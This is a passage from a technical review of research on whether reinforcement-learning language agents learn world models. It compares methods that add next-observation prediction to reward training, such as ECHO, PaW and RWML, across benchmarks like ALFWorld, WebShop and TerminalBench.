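Reward training made the agent far more successful but no better at predicting results. It may even have made the predictions worse, though the fall from 28 to 22 per cent amounts to about 15 cases and could be chance. The rise to 42 per cent is too large to be chance. Still, an agent that picks the right result 42 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 12.5 per cent, has at best a rough model of ALFWorld.

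Shrivastava and colleagues ran a larger test, in which agents predicted what the terminal returned after commands in 2,168 recorded attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Reward-only training barely changed the prediction loss, although it raised Qwen3-8B's success on held-out tasks from 34 to 55 per cent. When the researchers added prediction to the training, Qwen3-8B's loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 and 0.35 to 0.25 on two less familiar sets. Some of this improvement could come from learning the standard layout of terminal output, so the multiple-choice test is better evidence about transitions, even though it is much smaller.

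Neither comparison shows how a base model would have done. The model that Lu and colleagues started from had already gone through instruction tuning.

### What the added prediction did for the agents

Both groups took their prediction targets from logs that reward training had already produced, so the agents needed no extra attempts. A failed attempt is still a good record of what each command did. ECHO simply adds the two losses,

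L = L_reward + 0.05 × L_replies,

where L_replies is the ordinary prediction loss on the terminal's output. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on held-out tasks and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks, reward only | Held-out tasks, with prediction | TerminalBench-2.0, reward only | TerminalBench-2.0, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
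| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The gains on held-out tasks are fairly consistent. On TerminalBench-2.0, each agent made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, so the doubling for Qwen3-8B is a rise from 12 successes to 23. The agent that first learned from about 15,000 demonstrations gained one success.

PaW is more selective about what it trains on. It uses the 75 per cent of steps where the agent's choice of action was most uncertain, and gives prediction less weight on tasks the agent already does well. It also replaces the logarithmic penalty with one that gives less weight to unpredictable tokens, such as product codes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, PaW raised the 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter agent gained 3 percentage points on ALFWorld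 and 4 on WebShop.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether predicting any extra text would have helped. When they shuffled the replies so that the replies no longer matched the actions, success was 72.2 per cent on ALFWorld and 61.2 per cent on WebShop, close to the results of training on reward alone. Random tokens did no better. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning which results follow which actions.

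But training an agent to predict can also make it perform worse. When Lu and colleagues replaced their own prediction penalty with the ordinary logarithmic one, their agent scored 68.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 57.2 on WebShop, worse than with reward alone. ECHO uses the same logarithmic penalty successfully, perhaps because it gives the penalty so little weight. Shrivastava and colleagues found that at four times the chosen weight, training could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

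The penalty also affects what world model an agent can learn. For the reset button that works 70 per cent of the time, the logarithmic penalty is lowest when the model gives a restart a probability of 0.7. PaW's penalty for a token with probability p is 1 − p, but it drops to zero when p is above 0.2. Any estimate between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore incurs no penalty, so a model trained with PaW can learn that both results are possible without learning how likely each one is. This limitation matters less where most actions have fixed effects.

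### Rewarding the predictions themselves

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) presents RWML, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to predict the environment's replies, before any training on task success. Given the history and a proposed action, the model reasons and then writes a prediction of the reply. A separate network converts the predicted and actual replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the two are close enough. The training data come from the model's own attempts at the tasks.

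The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark with tools and a simulated customer. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for well-formed output only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised prediction of replies | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
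| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML alone raised scores by 19.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ²-Bench. Agents trained with RWML and then task reward beat agents trained on task reward alone by 6.9 and 5.7 points, respectively. They also had more training in total, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because supervised prediction before task reward didn't help on ALFWorld. Better formatting probably doesn't fully explain it either, since rewarding well-formed output barely helped.

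RWML greatly improved prediction. On 512 unseen samples per benchmark, the share of predictions that met the reward's standard rose from 16.8 to 76.2 per cent on ALFWorld and from 18.9 to 73.8 per cent on τ²-Bench. Human annotators who didn't know which model had made each prediction applied a stricter standard, and the share that met it rose from 11 to 67 per cent on ALFWorld and from 13 to 61 per cent on τ²-Bench. The comparison covers only the models before and after RWML, so it can't show whether task reward alone would have improved prediction, or whether the improvement lasted through later training on task reward.

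A prediction that is close in meaning can still be wrong in an important detail. In one published example, the task was to put a knife on a side table. The model predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It actually held two butter knives, two forks, a spoon and several other things, but no object labelled simply "knife". Like the usual reward for correct answers, RWML's reward favours predicting the most likely result over giving accurate probabilities.

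RWML shows that reinforcement learning can train prediction directly when the reward depends on the prediction. The contrast in these studies is therefore between training that scores predictions and training that scores only task success, and both can use rewards.

### Starting from an expert's actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, describes two ways to train language agents without any task reward. In the first, called implicit world modelling, the agent tries its own alternatives to an expert's recorded actions and learns to predict the result of each. It also learns to imitate the expert. In the second, a language model explains why the expert's action was better than the alternatives, and the agent learns from these explanations.

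According to *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Zhang and colleagues reported that imitation alone completed 78.1 per cent of familiar ALFWorld tasks and 64.1 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Adding predicted results raised these figures to 82.8 and 70.3. In the paper's own reproduction of the method, the gain was under one point on both kinds of task, from 84.9 to 85.6 and from 77.6 to 78.1. The imitation baseline in the reproduction was much stronger, which may have left less for prediction to add. On τ²-Bench, the version with predicted results averaged 43.3 per cent, and imitation alone averaged 43.7.

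### Predicting only the parts that matter

Search results and web pages contain a lot that an agent doesn't need. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train the agent to predict only the parts of the environment's reply that seem relevant to its next decision. They split each reply into sentences or web page blocks and, for each part, measure how likely the agent's actual next response would have been if it had seen only that part. They keep the parts that score at least half a standard deviation above the average, which left 7 to 13 per cent of the parts in their four published examples. They also give less weight to predictions that the model already makes confidently.

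They compared this method with training on reward alone and with ECHO. The tasks were WebShop and question answering with a search engine. "Multi-hop" questions require facts from more than one document. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Reward only | With ECHO | With selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single-hop questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, multi-hop questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
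| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, single-hop questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-hop questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Predicting whole replies sometimes made the smaller model worse than training on reward alone, but predicting only selected parts helped in every row of the results table. The smaller model's multi-hop score fell from 22.1 to 20.3 when selection was removed and the confidence weighting was kept.

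Ran and colleagues report only task scores, so their study doesn't show how well any of the agents predicted replies. Their method deliberately aims for a partial world model, like the value-equivalent models of Grimm and colleagues, which need to be right only about differences that affect the task. As Ran and colleagues acknowledge, a part that makes the agent's response more likely did not necessarily cause it. If the agent overlooks an important warning on a page, the method may also leave the warning out of training.

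It isn't obvious that a model learns any dynamics by predicting a search engine's replies. In one example, the question asks where the director of a film is based, and the selected text includes the phrase "based in Greenwich Village, New York City". A model that learns to predict this phrase has learned a fact about the director, but perhaps very little about how the search engine responds to queries.

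### How much depends on the behaviour in the data

*From Word to World* (2025) asks whether large language models can act as world models of text environments. Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, tested such world models in five environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop and social conversations. An agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the environment's reply to each, and the agent chose the action whose predicted reply it rated highest. The researchers compared three ways of building the world model: prompting a language model, fine-tuning it on recorded transitions, and having it look up similar transitions in a memory.

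An agent that relies on a poor world model can do worse than one that doesn't look ahead. For the model Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a language model graded the prompted simulator's accuracy at 4.0 out of 10 and the fine-tuned simulator's at 6.4. With no simulator, the agent earned 90 per cent of what it would earn with the real environment as its simulator. It earned 94 per cent with the fine-tuned simulator, but only 60 per cent with the prompted one.

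Ashok and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and looking up transitions worked better with more exploration and with more varied exploration. Fine-tuning gained more from additional data. The benefit of varied exploration fits the taxi experiments, in which networks learned more about the streets from random routes than from efficient ones.

An agent's own attempts vary in quality as well as range. On ALFWorld, 43 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's actions were invalid. When the RWML researchers trained the model on data from its own attempts without removing most of the easy predictions, its success rate on familiar tasks fell from 16 per cent to 3 per cent. When they used data from a scripted agent that made no invalid moves, the rate rose to 22 per cent without that filtering.

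Shrivastava and colleagues had a similar problem when they continued training an already trained agent on prediction alone, without reward. On three less familiar sets of tasks, they kept only attempts with valid commands, because the agent could otherwise learn to predict its own failures. Success then rose by 10.0 points on Python tasks and 5.2 on another set, but fell by 3.9 on the third. These figures are the best results within 100 training steps, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

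### Does reward alone fail to produce a world model?

The gains don't settle whether reward alone can give an agent a good world model. Predicting replies may have taught the agent things that reward alone would not have, or it may only have sped up learning that reward would have achieved eventually.

Some of the evidence supports this second explanation. On the combined internal tests, the Qwen3-8B agent trained by reward alone peaked at step 460 of 500, so it may still have been improving when training ended. With prediction added, the agent reached the same level at step 240. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a reward method that also compares individual steps raised the smaller agent's success on ALFWorld from 70.0 to 87.6 per cent without any prediction, a larger gain than the 7.9 points from adding prediction to the original method. Adding prediction to the better method gained only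 2.8 points. On WebShop, however, the gain from prediction did not shrink. It was 8.0 points with the original method and 9.1 with the better one.

The most striking result also concerns how an agent gets started. Llama 3.2 3B completed 4.0 per cent of WebShop tasks after training on reward alone and 62.2 per cent after PaW. The reward-only agent faced something like the base model barrier, while prediction gave the PaW agent something to learn until it began to succeed. This doesn't show what reward would have taught an agent that was already succeeding regularly.

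Qwen3-14B's result is harder to explain as faster learning. The model peaked at step 380 both with and without prediction, but its peak was higher with prediction. Shrivastava and colleagues did not train beyond 500 steps, so a much longer run could still close the gap.

The direct tests are better evidence than the gains because they measured prediction. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, reward training raised an agent's success rate from 4 to 70 per cent without improving its ability to predict results, though further training might have improved it. I expect the same of other agents of this size trained in similar environments, but two studies of models with at most 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones.

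These results are consistent with the theorems on competent agents. If every ALFWorld task is solvable, an agent that completes 70 per cent of them has an average regret of about 0.3. Even if it did equally well on the diagnostic goals, Nayebi's theorem would allow an average error of 0.3 in its transition probabilities, however long the goals. An agent that completes 5 per cent of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks would have a regret of about 0.95, which is too high for the theorem to limit the error. The best agent in these experiments completed 91.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, and a regret of 0.08 on the diagnostic goals would be low enough for a useful guarantee. But ALFWorld's tasks are household chores, not diagnostic goals, so success at them doesn't establish that guarantee.

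The direct tests could also have missed knowledge that an agent acts on but that its predictions don't reflect. They measured the probabilities that the network gave to the environment's text, whereas the theorems are about what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. Reward training adjusts an agent's choices but lets its predictions of the environment's replies drift. Researchers could check for such knowledge by giving the starting model, the reward-only agent and the agent trained on both objectives the same bets about what an action will do, then comparing the transition probabilities implied by their choices, but none of these studies did so.
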